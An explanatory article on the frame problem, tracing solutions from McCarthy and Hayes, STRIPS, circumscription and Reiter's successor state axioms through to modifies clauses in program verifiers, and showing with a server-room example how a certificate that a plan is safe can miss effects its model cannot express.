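# The frame problem and certifying what an AI plan leaves unchanged

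## What is the frame problem, and why does a safety proof run into it?

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating in formal logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a course of action achieves its goal. Most actions change a few things and leave nearly everything else the same, but a proof can use only its premises and what follows from them, so listing everything that stays the same would take a very large number of premises. Philosophers later applied the name to a broader puzzle about how a mind picks out which beliefs to reconsider after something happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the narrow, logical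 problem is more or less solved, but many philosophers still regard the broader one as a threat to some theories of mind.

The narrow problem matters again because some AI safety researchers want proof that a system's plan is safe before the system carries it out. A safe plan is largely one that leaves certain things alone, so much of the proof must show that those things do not change.

### The telephone example

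Suppose that a person p wants to talk to a person q, and plans to look up q's number in the phone book and then dial it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down seven premises that seem to cover the case:

1. p has a phone book.
2. The book lists q.
3. Anyone who has a phone book and looks up a listed person then knows that person's number.
4. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home gets into conversation with them.
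5. q is at home.
6. A certain object is a telephone.
7. p has that object.

The premises do not imply that p ends up talking to q. At the start, q is at home and p has the telephone, but p dials only after the lookup, and no premise covers where q is or what p has by then. A conclusion follows logically only if it holds in every case in which the premises hold, and all seven premises hold in a bizarre world where telephones vanish whenever somebody consults a phone book. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by rewriting the third premise so that, after the lookup, q is still wherever q was and p still has whatever p had. They called these additions "quite ad hoc".

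Their formal vocabulary is still in use. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write one down in full, so people state facts about situations instead, using fluents. A *fluent* is a function that takes a situation and returns a value: raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and the height of a falling ball is a fluent with a number as its value. An *action* leads from one situation to another, and result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when p carries out action a in situation s. A *frame axiom* is a formula saying that one particular action leaves one particular fluent unchanged. The telephone proof needs this one, among others:

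has(p, x, s) → has(p, x, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s))

In words: if p has some object x, then p still has x after looking up q in the phone book.

Each such axiom pairs one action with one fluent, so McCarthy and Hayes reckoned that n actions and m fluents might require mn conditions. With 50 actions and 200 fluents, that means up to 10,000, though the true figure is a little lower because some pairs are real effects and need no frame axiom. *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* puts the number on the order of 2 × A × F, for A actions and F fluents, which allows one axiom for a true fluent staying true and another for a false one staying false. On either count, a designer who adds a single fluent to the 50-action model has to write dozens of new formulas, nearly all of them obvious. In a 1987 passage that opens *Monotonic Solution of the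 Frame Problem*, Hayes described the frustration: it feels as though there ought to be an economical way to say what an action changes without also listing what it doesn't, yet there seems to be no other way.

The word "frame" comes from one of the remedies McCarthy and Hayes sketched. A designer attaches a set of fluents to a frame, describes each action by the fluents it changes, and presumes that the rest stay the same. Logicians spent the next two decades making that presumption precise.

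### What a safety proof consists of

McCarthy and Hayes already had in mind a proof checker called the Missouri program, whose motto was "Show me". An experimenter would give it the steps of a proof, and the program would check them rather than look for plans itself. Once it had verified a proof that it should act, it would act.

Current proposals for provably safe AI have a similar structure, and four terms recur in them. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a plan meets the specification within the world model. If the plan passes, the result is a *certificate*, a proof that an outsider can check without trusting whoever or whatever produced the plan.

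Simpler certificates are routine in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) explains that a plan is usually its own certificate. A small program called a plan validator executes the steps one by one in the model and checks that they reach the goal. Researchers have proved some validators correct, but only with respect to a semantics of the planning formalism, the rules that define what a plan means. Those rules take the model as given, so the proof doesn't show that the model fits the building in which a robot will carry out the plan.

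These modern certificates still contain frame axioms. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) produce certificates for a harder claim, that a plan is optimal. They translate each action into a constraint with one term for every variable in the model. The term fixes the variable's new value if the action affects it, and otherwise sets its value after the action equal to its value before. Across all actions, these equalities make up the full list of non-effects that McCarthy and Hayes did not want to write out by hand. A computer can generate that list from the much shorter list of effects, so 10,000 entries are no longer much of a burden.

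"World model" has a second meaning in current AI, which is easy to confuse with the one above. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, uses the term for an internal representation that lets a system interpret its environment and anticipate how it will develop. Such models can predict very well. But learning that collisions are more common in poor visibility does not show how safety changes when visibility deteriorates or a sensor degrades, which safety engineers need to know. Zou adds that operational assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside such models. A learned model may therefore forecast accurately without giving a verifier anything like a frame axiom.

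### A server room with one vent

A small example shows how a valid certificate can accompany real harm. A planner has to cool a server room, and its world model has three actions and three fluents:

| Action | RoomHot | VentOpen | CoolerOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVent | becomes false | becomes true | unchanged |
| CloseVent | unchanged | becomes false | unchanged |
| RunCooler | becomes false | unchanged | becomes true |

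Five of the nine action-fluent pairs are effects. The other four are non-effects, so the model needs four frame axioms.

At the start, the room is hot, the vent is shut and the cooler is off. The safety specification requires that the room end up not hot and that every other fluent end with its starting value. The proposed plan is to open the vent and then close it.

Opening the vent makes RoomHot false and VentOpen true, and a frame axiom keeps CoolerOn false. Closing the vent makes VentOpen false again, and two more frame axioms keep RoomHot and CoolerOn false. The final state differs from the first only in that the room is no longer hot. (Without the axiom linking CloseVent to RoomHot, the proof would fail as the telephone proof did, because nothing would rule out that closing the vent heats the room.) The plan therefore meets the specification, and the verifier issues a certificate that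 it cools the room and leaves everything else unchanged.

The vent leads to a storeroom full of vaccines, and the hot air ruins them.

Every step in the proof is correct, but "every other fluent" covers only the vent and the cooler, because the model has no fluent for the storeroom or anything in it. A situation in the 1969 sense is the state of the whole universe, so the situation after the plan includes the spoiled vaccines. The planner's model, however, has only eight possible states, one for each combination of its three true-or-false fluents. The world with good vaccines and the world with ruined ones correspond to the same state, so no formula in the model's vocabulary can distinguish them.

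### Brevity and truth

People tend to conflate two questions under the name "frame problem". One is how to write non-effects down briefly, and the other is how anyone knows that they are true.

Stating the frame axioms more concisely does not make them true. Suppose a logician finds a single rule that implies all 10,000 frame axioms of the larger model. If one of those axioms is false, so is the rule, and the error is harder to see because nobody reads the axioms one at a time. Generating the axioms by computer has the same drawback, because the computer marks a fluent as unchanged when the designer listed no effect on it, and the designer may have forgotten one.

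One of the four axioms in the server-room model says that closing the vent leaves RoomHot unchanged. This is true for some minutes at best, because the servers give off heat all the time, and with the vent shut and the cooler off the room will soon be hot again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. Moving an object does not normally change its colour, and a designer might well write that down as a frame axiom, but the axiom fails if someone moves an object into a pot of paint. An engineer who checks the table carefully enough can find mistakes like these because RoomHot and colour are both in the vocabulary, but the table has no entry for the vaccines.

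Philosophers came to the question of truth in a different way. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only once it has worked out all the consequences of its action, and philosophers ask how it could ever determine that it has done so. A verifier is in much the same position, except that other people will rely on its answer.

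McCarthy and Hayes saw part of this. They warned that *result*, the function that gives the outcome of an action, is defined only in certain representations of the world, not in the world itself. They considered this a flaw in their formalism, but one they could work with. They were designing a program that would act on its own conclusions, and mistakes by such a program are often tolerable.

### What a mistake costs

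In ordinary planning, a false assumption about what stays the same usually makes the plan fail. If a flatmate borrows the telephone while p is leafing through the phone book, p reaches for it, finds it gone, and has to think of something else. This is a nuisance, but p notices the error because the plan required the telephone.

A verifier that relies on the same kind of assumption can approve a harmful plan, and the harm may not interfere with the goal. In the server room, the temperature falls, the vent is shut again and the task counts as done. The planner then has no reason to try anything else, and anyone relying on the certificate could reasonably decide not to check the storeroom.

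*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) contrasts two effects of the closed-world assumption, a related convention in planning software that treats any fact missing from the database as false. If a system has no information about whether a stove works, a verifier using this assumption must reject a plan to cook on it. That may waste a good plan, but nobody gets hurt. If a sensor fails to report that a container holds a flammable liquid, the verifier concludes that the contents are not flammable, which could be catastrophic. The assumption is therefore cautious when the missing fact is a precondition of the plan, but reckless when it is a hazard that should have blocked the plan.

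The paper's remedy is to treat missing facts as unknown instead of false. This helps with the container, because the system has a word for "flammable" and can check whether it applies. It would not have saved the vaccines, because a system can flag a fact as unknown only if it can express that fact.

After setting out the telephone example in their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes listed ways in which the plan could still go wrong: the page with q's number might be missing, someone might have inked the number out, or the phone system might be out of order. They described the difficulty as the "impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong". This difficulty concerns the conditions under which an action succeeds, and later writers treat it separately from the frame problem, as the qualification problem. But McCarthy and Hayes thought that one device might deal with both. They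 proposed a logical operator, *normally*, that would let a program conclude that dialling probably leads to a conversation, provided it had no information to the contrary.

They called the idea very tentative. It is sensible for a program that makes telephone calls, because the program can assume things are normal and try again when they are not. A certificate that relied on the same assumption would guarantee only that the plan does no harm as long as nothing unusual is going on, such as somebody storing vaccines on the other side of the vent.

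## How did logicians learn to say that nothing else changes?

The first working solution to the frame problem kept the presumption that nothing else changes outside the logic. Later solutions expressed it in logic, so that a program could prove that something stays the same. All of them infer what an action leaves unchanged from a list of what it changes, and they differ mainly in how explicit they make the requirement that the list be complete.

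### STRIPS: what the list omits stays as it was

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planner for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes at the Stanford Research Institute. Green's earlier planner had done everything by theorem proving. It needed frame axioms stating, for instance, that objects stay put when the robot moves. If a plan depended on the position of some box, the program might have to prove after every move that the box was still there. Nilsson and Fikes decided to name only the relations that an action affects and to "assume that the unnamed relations remain valid".

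A year later Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in the journal version of *STRIPS*, wrote out the operator for pushing an object k from place m to place n:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

To work out the state of the world after a push, the program takes its current facts, removes those on the delete list, adds those on the add list and leaves the rest alone. In the server room, OpenVent deletes RoomHot and adds VentOpen, CloseVent deletes VentOpen, and RunCooler deletes RoomHot and adds CoolerOn. The five effects take five entries, and nobody writes down the four non-effects.

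The drawback is that STRIPS no longer proves that facts persist. Nilsson and Fikes had an "extra-logical mechanism" do the updating and used theorem proving only within a single state, to check whether a precondition or a goal held there. When one box is pushed, a STRIPS planner keeps another box's position unchanged because it has no instruction to alter it, not because it has proved that the box stays there. Thielscher (1999) notes in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that the method also requires complete information about the state of the world, whereas most intelligent behaviour has to manage with partial information.

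Even in 1970 the lists were a problem, because whoever described an action could not list in advance every derived fact it might make false. For example, the planner might work out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other and store that as a separate fact, which becomes false if the robot then pushes one of them away. Nilsson and Fikes worked around this by choosing some relations, such as position, as primitive. The planner stored each derived fact with a record of the primitive facts it depended on, and checked that those still held before using the derived fact.

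### Persistence by default, and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians wanted to derive the persistence of facts from a general rule, now known as the common sense law of inertia, that an action does not change a fact unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. With the inertia rule, however, someone who has concluded that a moved object keeps its colour has to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the object landed in a pot of paint.

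McCarthy's proposal used a predicate for abnormality, AB. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give its central axiom, where T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))

The formula means that if f is true in s, and nothing about event e makes f abnormal there, then f is still true afterwards. This one formula replaces all the frame axioms, provided that ¬AB can be derived in the ordinary cases. McCarthy derived it using *circumscription*, which adds the assumption that AB applies only where the other axioms force it to. A model of the axioms is a way the world could be that makes them all true. A model is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities and no new ones. Under circumscription, a statement follows from the axioms if it is true in every minimal model.

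Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tried this on a very short story. A person, called Fred in later versions, is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots Fred. Besides the persistence axiom there are three premises: Fred is alive in S0; after Load, the gun is loaded; and if the gun is loaded when Shoot happens, then Fred is dead afterwards and Alive counts as abnormal for that event. Obviously Fred should die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

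| Situation | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, start | alive | alive |
| S1, after Load | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after Wait | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after Shoot | dead | alive |
| Abnormal | Alive, during Shoot | Loaded, during Wait |

We build the expected model by starting at S0 and assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless an axiom requires it. Loading the gun doesn't affect whether Fred is alive, so he is still alive in S1. Waiting doesn't affect Fred or the gun, so in S2 Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded. The shooting axiom then applies and forces one abnormality.

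In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. The persistence axiom keeps the gun loaded only if Loaded is not abnormal for that event, and no premise rules out that abnormality. Since the gun is empty in S2, the shooting axiom does not apply and Alive can persist normally. Neither model's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so both models are minimal. Counting abnormalities would not separate them either, since each model has one. We can therefore conclude only that either Fred dies or the gun became unloaded during the wait.

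The unwanted model avoids an abnormality at the end by including one in the middle. Circumscription allows this because it minimises changes without regard to what caused them. Several repairs followed. One was to prefer models in which changes happen as late as possible, which correctly predicts that Fred dies. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, researchers then found other examples that this rule handles badly.

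Raymond Reiter had proposed a more direct rule in 1980, the *frame default*: if x has a property before an action, and it is consistent to assume that x has it afterwards, conclude that it does. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that the Yale paper never tested this rule. Hanks and McDermott had restated their example using defaults but kept the abnormality predicate. In 1987, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked similarly, and the frame default came back into favour. A Prolog program describes an effect with a rule that infers the consequence from the cause, never the reverse. No rule in the shooting story unloads the gun, so it is still loaded after the wait and Fred dies.

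Default persistence has another weakness, which matters more for safety. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, considers a robot that drops an object. Under the effect axiom, the object breaks if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is. Minimising change leads to the conclusion that the object does not break and therefore was not fragile, which rules out a hazard without any evidence that it is absent.

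### Listing the possible causes of a change

Schubert, adapting work by Andrew Haas, instead stayed within classical logic and listed the possible causes of each change. If the robot was holding a box and no longer is, it must have put the box down or dropped it. Walking is neither of these, so the robot is still holding the box after a walk. Schubert called a formula that lists these causes an *explanation closure axiom*. One such axiom can replace many frame axioms, because only a few of the many possible actions can end a given state of affairs.

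In the fragile-object example, the closure axiom says that an object breaks only if someone drops it. If the robot drops a cup of unknown fragility, the axioms correctly imply neither "broken" nor "not broken". In another of Schubert's examples, a robot picks up a box and walks away from a spot where there is also a video camera. The axioms don't settle whether the camera is still there afterwards, since it may be attached to the robot. A STRIPS planner would treat the camera as still there.

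Schubert insisted that a closure axiom is "a domain fact". Somebody has to know that dropping is the only way for things to break in this setting, because that can't be deduced from the axiom about what dropping does. Schubert added that a more realistic setting would have to allow for objects being struck or crushed.

### Reiter's successor state axiom

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned this approach into a routine procedure. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, set out how it works. Write do(a, s) for the situation that results from action a in situation s, and take one fluent F. Collect every effect axiom that makes F true and merge their conditions into a single formula, γ⁺(a, s). Merge the conditions for F becoming false into γ⁻(a, s). The effect axioms now amount to two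 formulas:

1. γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))
2. γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

These cover changes only. The *completeness assumption* is that they cover all the changes, so that F never becomes true unless γ⁺ holds and never becomes false unless γ⁻ holds:

3. ¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)
4. F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)

Together the four formulas give the *successor state axiom*, where ≡ means "if and only if":

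F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F is true after an action exactly when either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

We can check the derivation in both directions, starting from the right-hand side. If γ⁺ holds, formula 1 makes F true after the action. If F was true before and γ⁻ does not hold, F stays true, because by formula 4 it can become false only if γ⁻ holds. For the other direction, we assume that F is true after the action. If F was false before, formula 3 gives γ⁺. If F was true before, γ⁻ cannot hold, because formula 2 would then have made F false. The effect axioms must also not contradict each other, so no action may satisfy both γ⁺ and γ⁻.

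Bacchus and colleagues apply this to breakage. An object is broken after an action if and only if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or exploding a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. No other action changes whether the object is broken, however many other actions there are. Elsewhere they mention that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change an object's colour, which nobody has to state separately any more.

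The server room needs three axioms:

- RoomHot(do(a, s)) ≡ RoomHot(s) ∧ a ≠ OpenVent ∧ a ≠ RunCooler
- VentOpen(do(a, s)) ≡ a = OpenVent ∨ (VentOpen(s) ∧ a ≠ CloseVent)
- CoolerOn(do(a, s)) ≡ a = RunCooler ∨ CoolerOn(s)

The first has no γ⁺ because no action in the table heats the room, and the third has no γ⁻ because none switches the cooler off. To prove that OpenVent leaves CoolerOn unchanged, put OpenVent in place of a in the third axiom:

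CoolerOn(do(OpenVent, s)) ≡ OpenVent = RunCooler ∨ CoolerOn(s)

Reiter's theories also contain *unique-name axioms*, according to which actions with different names are different actions. So "OpenVent = RunCooler" is false, and what remains is:

CoolerOn(do(OpenVent, s)) ≡ CoolerOn(s)

The cooler is on after the vent opens if and only if it was on before. This non-effect needed its own frame axiom in the original table, but it now follows from a formula that mentions only an effect, because the formula uses ≡. With a plain arrow from right to left, the cooler would be on if somebody ran it or if it was already on, but it could also come on for some other reason.

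The same substitution also works for the whole plan. After OpenVent and then CloseVent, the room is hot if and only if it was hot after OpenVent, because CloseVent is neither of the two cooling actions. It was not hot after OpenVent, so it is not hot after CloseVent. Working backwards like this until only the starting situation is left is called *regression*, and a verifier can do it mechanically.

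### How much shorter is it?

For the server room, three successor state axioms replace five effect axioms and four frame axioms. The saving grows with the size of the model. With 50 actions and 200 fluents, Reiter's method needs 200 successor state axioms, while the older method might need nearly 10,000 frame axioms in addition to its effect axioms. Reiter's method also needs 50 precondition axioms, one for each action, and the unique-name axioms. These amount to 1,225 inequalities, one for each pair of actions, but a single general rule can generate them.

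Schubert compares the total length of the axioms rather than their number, since an axiom for a fluent that 30 actions affect will be long. Making a list of causes exhaustive roughly means changing "if" to "if and only if", so stating the non-effects adds little to the length needed to state the effects. Schubert presents this as a claim about the kind of theories people naturally write, not as a theorem.

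Thielscher separates the *representational* frame problem, the effort of specifying non-effects, from the *inferential* one, the effort of computing them, and says that successor state axioms solve only the first. If the last step of a twenty-step plan depends on a fact from the start, a program must still carry that fact through each step in between. Thielscher's own system reduces this work by treating the whole state as a single term, so that one update carries over all the unchanged fluents.

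Thielscher's running example also shows how much one can prove from a completeness assumption. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. A witness is sure that the nephew had no chance to poison the tea beforehand. In the model, a drink can become poisoned only if someone mixes something poisonous into it, so the milk must have been poisoned. The reasoning is valid, but it would lead to the same conclusion if the nephew had actually smeared the poison on the rim of the cup.

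### Indirect effects

The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of accounting for the indirect effects of actions without listing each effect under every action that can cause it. Flipping a switch turns on a lamp, the lamp lights the room, and a person can now read there, but people wouldn't naturally describe the switch by its effect on reading. Logicians usually capture such connections with a *state constraint*, a formula that must hold in every situation. Bacchus and colleagues warn that constraints can contain hidden effect axioms, which would make the completeness assumption false.

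Suppose that the server room has an alarm that rings whenever the vent is open. The designer adds a fluent AlarmOn and the constraint VentOpen(s) → AlarmOn(s). No action in the table affects the alarm directly, so Reiter's procedure, applied to the table alone, gives:

AlarmOn(do(a, s)) ≡ AlarmOn(s)

According to this axiom, the alarm never changes. At the start, it is silent and the vent is shut. After OpenVent, the constraint requires the alarm to ring, but the axiom requires it to stay silent. The theory now contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the safety of any plan. If the designer removes the contradiction by deleting the constraint, the theory becomes consistent, but the verifier will prove the false conclusion that opening the vent leaves the alarm silent.

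The right repair is to build the constraint into the axiom, but this must be done carefully. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, shows why with a simplified feedwater system from a power plant. If the power supply and the pump are both working normally and the pump is on, water enters a pipe called the header. When someone turns on the pump, minimising change allows three outcomes: water flows, the power supply fails, or the pump breaks. Each satisfies the constraint with one further change, so minimising change allows a failure with no cause, just as it allowed the gun to unload itself.

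To fix this, McIlraith reads each constraint in one direction, from causes on the left to a consequence on the right. The constraint about the header can then explain a change in the flow of water but not a change in the power supply. A mechanical procedure merges the constraints with the direct effects to produce successor state axioms, as before. It requires chains of influence without loops, so it does not cover devices with feedback. The axioms can also become very long. The one for water entering the header has to cover the pump, the power supply, manual filling and a siphon that keeps the water running after the pump is switched off.

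### Can logic justify the completeness assumption?

McIlraith's procedure includes the completeness assumption as an explicit step and extends it to indirect effects. The assumption is that the merged axioms describe all the conditions under which a fluent can change. McIlraith was not satisfied with what the paper calls a "loose appeal" to this assumption and looked for an independent justification in circumscription.

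The fluents are arranged in layers, with causes below their consequences. In the feedwater system, the condition of the pump and the power supply is in the bottom layer, the flow of water is above it, and the alarm is above that. McIlraith's version of circumscription minimises changes in the bottom layer first, even if that means more changes higher up. It therefore selects an outcome in which water flows rather than one in which the power suddenly fails. The method also holds the facts before an action fixed and compares only that action's possible outcomes. This solves the Yale problem, because during the wait a gun that stays loaded involves less change than one that unloads itself, whatever happens later.

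McIlraith proved that, for situations reachable by possible actions, the minimal models are exactly the models of the successor state axioms. The result requires that no possible action make a fluent both true and false. When there are no indirect effects, these axioms are the ones Reiter had proposed.

Anyone who accepts the listed effects and constraints, and assumes that nothing changes without a cause among them, must therefore accept Reiter's axioms. But the theorem justifies only the step from the list to the non-effects, and leaves open whether the list is right. If opening the vent shuts off the cooler and nobody has written this down, circumscription produces the same false axiom for CoolerOn as Reiter's procedure does. McIlraith's practical judgement is that assuming the list is right may fail in some domains but is reasonable for industrial equipment with a fixed number of components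 and a controlled environment.

### Unlisted preconditions

The telephone example already showed the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a switch that lights a lamp, provided that a war has not destroyed the power line to the house. They consider the problem one of modelling more than of logic, since any representation leaves out some of the physical situation.

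Logic can help with preconditions that follow from what the designer has already written. In the feedwater system, the pump must never be on during manual filling. McIlraith's procedure turns this constraint into the precondition that the pump can be turned on only when manual filling is off. The procedure cannot add a precondition that nobody thought of.

A missing precondition can invalidate predictions about what an action leaves unchanged, as well as predictions about what it changes. If the vent motor jams, the vent stays shut and the room stays hot. The full version of Reiter's axiom applies only to actions that are possible in the situation, a condition omitted above to keep the formulas short. If the theory counts an action as possible when it isn't, the axiom doesn't justify either kind of prediction. Actions that go wrong also tend to have other effects. A jammed motor may trip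 a circuit breaker and stop the cooler, but under the axiom for CoolerOn a running cooler never stops. The theory then omits an effect as well as a precondition, so the completeness assumption is false.

### Is the problem solved?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", but with qualifications. A full solution has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and the entry describes the existing solutions as adequate for logic-based AI research. Reiter's title was more guarded, with the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)", and McIlraith reused the "(sometimes)" in a title.

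The verdict is fair on the question of how to write non-effects down briefly. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues state that the frame problem concerns how to encode actions, not which fluents to choose. In that sense, Reiter's method succeeds for actions that happen one at a time and have definite outcomes, and later work has extended it. Bacchus and colleagues, for example, treat an unreliable movement as one of many exact movements, and the robot doesn't know which. A conclusion is safe to draw if it holds for every movement it could have been.

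The non-effects therefore follow by ordinary proof if the listed effects are all the ways in which the fluents can change, the preconditions are right, and different names stand for different actions. The basic formalism also allows only known actions, with no hidden actions or unnamed events, which Brachman and Levesque (2005) count among its limitations. For example, no listed action covers the servers warming the room back up after the vent closes. Schubert was content to work with "causally insulated" worlds, free of "booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes".

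A designer who finds a missing effect has to update the list, derive the affected axiom again, and recheck every certificate that relied on the old one. Suppose RunCooler also opens the vent. The existing axiom for VentOpen implies that a shut vent stays shut when the cooler runs, so simply adding a new effect axiom would create a contradiction.

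## How do program verifiers prove that code leaves other data alone?

Someone verifying a program has an advantage over someone modeling a building, because the code that makes the changes is available. A tool can compare a list of effects with every statement that might write to memory, and so try to prove that the list is complete instead of assuming it. Software engineers still had to find a good way to write the list.

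Program verifiers usually specify a procedure, a named piece of code that other code can call, with a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition must hold when the call starts, and the postcondition must hold when it ends. Suppose a payroll procedure's postcondition is that Ann's salary is 100 higher than before. A procedure that gives Ann the raise and deletes everyone else's records would satisfy this postcondition.

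Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter analysed this gap in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995). They observed that specifications become long and hard to change when the writer must also list everything that stays the same, particularly in object-oriented programs, where one kind of object inherits procedures from another. They borrowed explanation closure axioms from AI, with which the specifier states which procedures can change each piece of data and when. They also suggested an algorithm that generates these axioms from postconditions in a restricted language. They said the axioms also help specifiers notice things they forgot to put in the postconditions.

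Most verification tools attach the list to the procedure instead of to the data.

### Modifies clauses and havoc

A *modifies clause* lists the data that a procedure may change, and everything else must stay the same. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, shows why the clause is needed with an example that uses two counters. The method increment1 adds one to counter1, and its postcondition correctly describes this change. A test sets both counters to zero, calls increment1 and asserts that counter2 is still zero. OpenJML cannot prove the assertion, even though the method never changes counter2.

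The assertion fails because the verifier is *modular*. It checks a procedure's body once against its contract (the precondition, the postcondition and the modifies clause). At each call it uses only the contract, so a programmer can rewrite the body without rechecking every caller. The postcondition of increment1 does not mention counter2. A programmer could add to it that counter2 keeps its old value, but the tutorial rejects this as a general technique, partly because a caller may have variables not visible from inside the method.

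Verifiers handle a call mainly with two operations, *havoc* and *assume*. Havocking a variable means treating it as if it could have any value, and assuming a formula means discarding the values that don't satisfy it. In an example from *Boogie and Boogaloo*, a set of ETH Zurich lecture slides, havocking x and then assuming x × x = 169 leaves two possible values, 13 and −13.

LARA's *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, applies both operations to a program with three variables, x, y and z. The procedure inc adds one to y and requires that y not be negative. A caller sets y to 0 and x to 2, calls inc, and asserts that x is still 2. Without a modifies clause, the verifier replaces the call with four steps:

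1. Save the present value of y as y1.
2. Check the precondition, y ≥ 0.
3. Havoc x, y and z.
4. Assume the postcondition, y = y1 + 1.

Afterwards y must be 1, but x could be anything, so the assertion fails. If the programmer adds "modifies y" to inc, step 3 havocs only y, so the verifier keeps the value 2 for x and the assertion holds. The clause doesn't mention x or z, and it wouldn't need to change if somebody added a fourth variable.

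The caller can rely on the clause because the verifier has also checked the body of inc. If the body assigned a value to z, the verifier would reject inc.

Tools differ in what they do when the clause is missing. OpenJML assumes that the method may change everything, and its tutorial warns that it is then very hard to prove anything about a program that calls the method. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method without a clause may not modify any existing object. Dafny's default looks like the logicians' presumption of persistence, but an omission has a different result:

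| | No list at all | One real effect missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS or Reiter's axioms | Every fluent persists | The fluent persists in the model but not in reality |
| OpenJML | Callers can prove almost nothing | The verifier rejects the method |
| Dafny | The verifier rejects the method if it writes to existing objects | The verifier rejects the method |

An omission from a list in either verifier takes somebody an afternoon to fix, whereas in a planning model it can produce a false proof. However, verifiers accept some lists without checking them. If a program calls a library whose source code is unavailable, somebody has to write the library's contract by hand, and every caller's proof then depends on that contract being correct.

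Verifiers and specification languages also differ in what "modifies" means. In Dafny it means "writes to", so a method may not write to an unlisted field even if it later restores the old value. According to Dafny's manual, JML, the specification language that OpenJML uses, has the same rule, but another verifier, KeY, allows a change to an unlisted field if the method undoes it before returning. ACSL, a specification language for C, also allows such temporary changes. A procedure that opened the server-room vent and closed it again would have to list the vent in Dafny but not in ACSL. The difference may not matter to a caller who looks only at the final state, but the vaccines spoil while the vent is open.

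### Two names for one location

You can tell from their names that the variables x, y and z are three separate places in memory. Programs also use *pointers*, variables that hold the address of a place in memory. Two pointers can hold the same address, which makes them *aliases* for that place.

Suppose the procedure clear(p) stores 0 in the cell that p points to, and its modifies clause lists "the cell at p". A caller has another pointer, q, to a cell containing 7. If p and q are aliases, meaning they point to the same cell, the call replaces the 7 with 0. A verifier that only compared the descriptions "the cell at p" and "the cell at q" would then wrongly conclude that the 7 survives, because the descriptions differ.

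Reiter's unique-name axioms ensure that different names refer to different actions, but a verifier can't assume the same of pointers, because two pointers often refer to the same location. File paths have this problem too. A directory junction gives a folder a second path, so deleting files under one path can remove files that their owner knows by another.

Dafny's verifier handles aliases by comparing objects instead of names. Leino (2016), in *Specification and Verification of OO Software*, defines Dafny by translating it into a simpler language called Boogie. The translation represents the *heap*, the memory that a program reaches through pointers, as one large table with a value for each object o and field f. At a call, the verifier havocs the whole table and then assumes a formula of this kind:

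for every o and f: if o existed before the call and o ∉ M, then H′(o, f) = H(o, f)

Here M is the set of objects in the modifies clause, and H and H′ are the heap before and after the call. To show that the call leaves an object q unchanged, the verifier has to prove, when checking the caller, that q is not in M. For clear(p), this means proving that q ≠ p. If that proof fails, the verifier cannot assume that q still has its old value.

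Some facts, such as whether an array is sorted, depend on many memory locations at once. Dafny therefore has *reads clauses*, which list the memory that a function's result may depend on. If the function that tests whether array a is sorted reads only a, and a method modifies only a different array b, then a is still sorted after the call. STRIPS similarly stored each derived fact with the primitive facts it depended on. Dafny's verifier also checks that the function reads nothing outside its clause.

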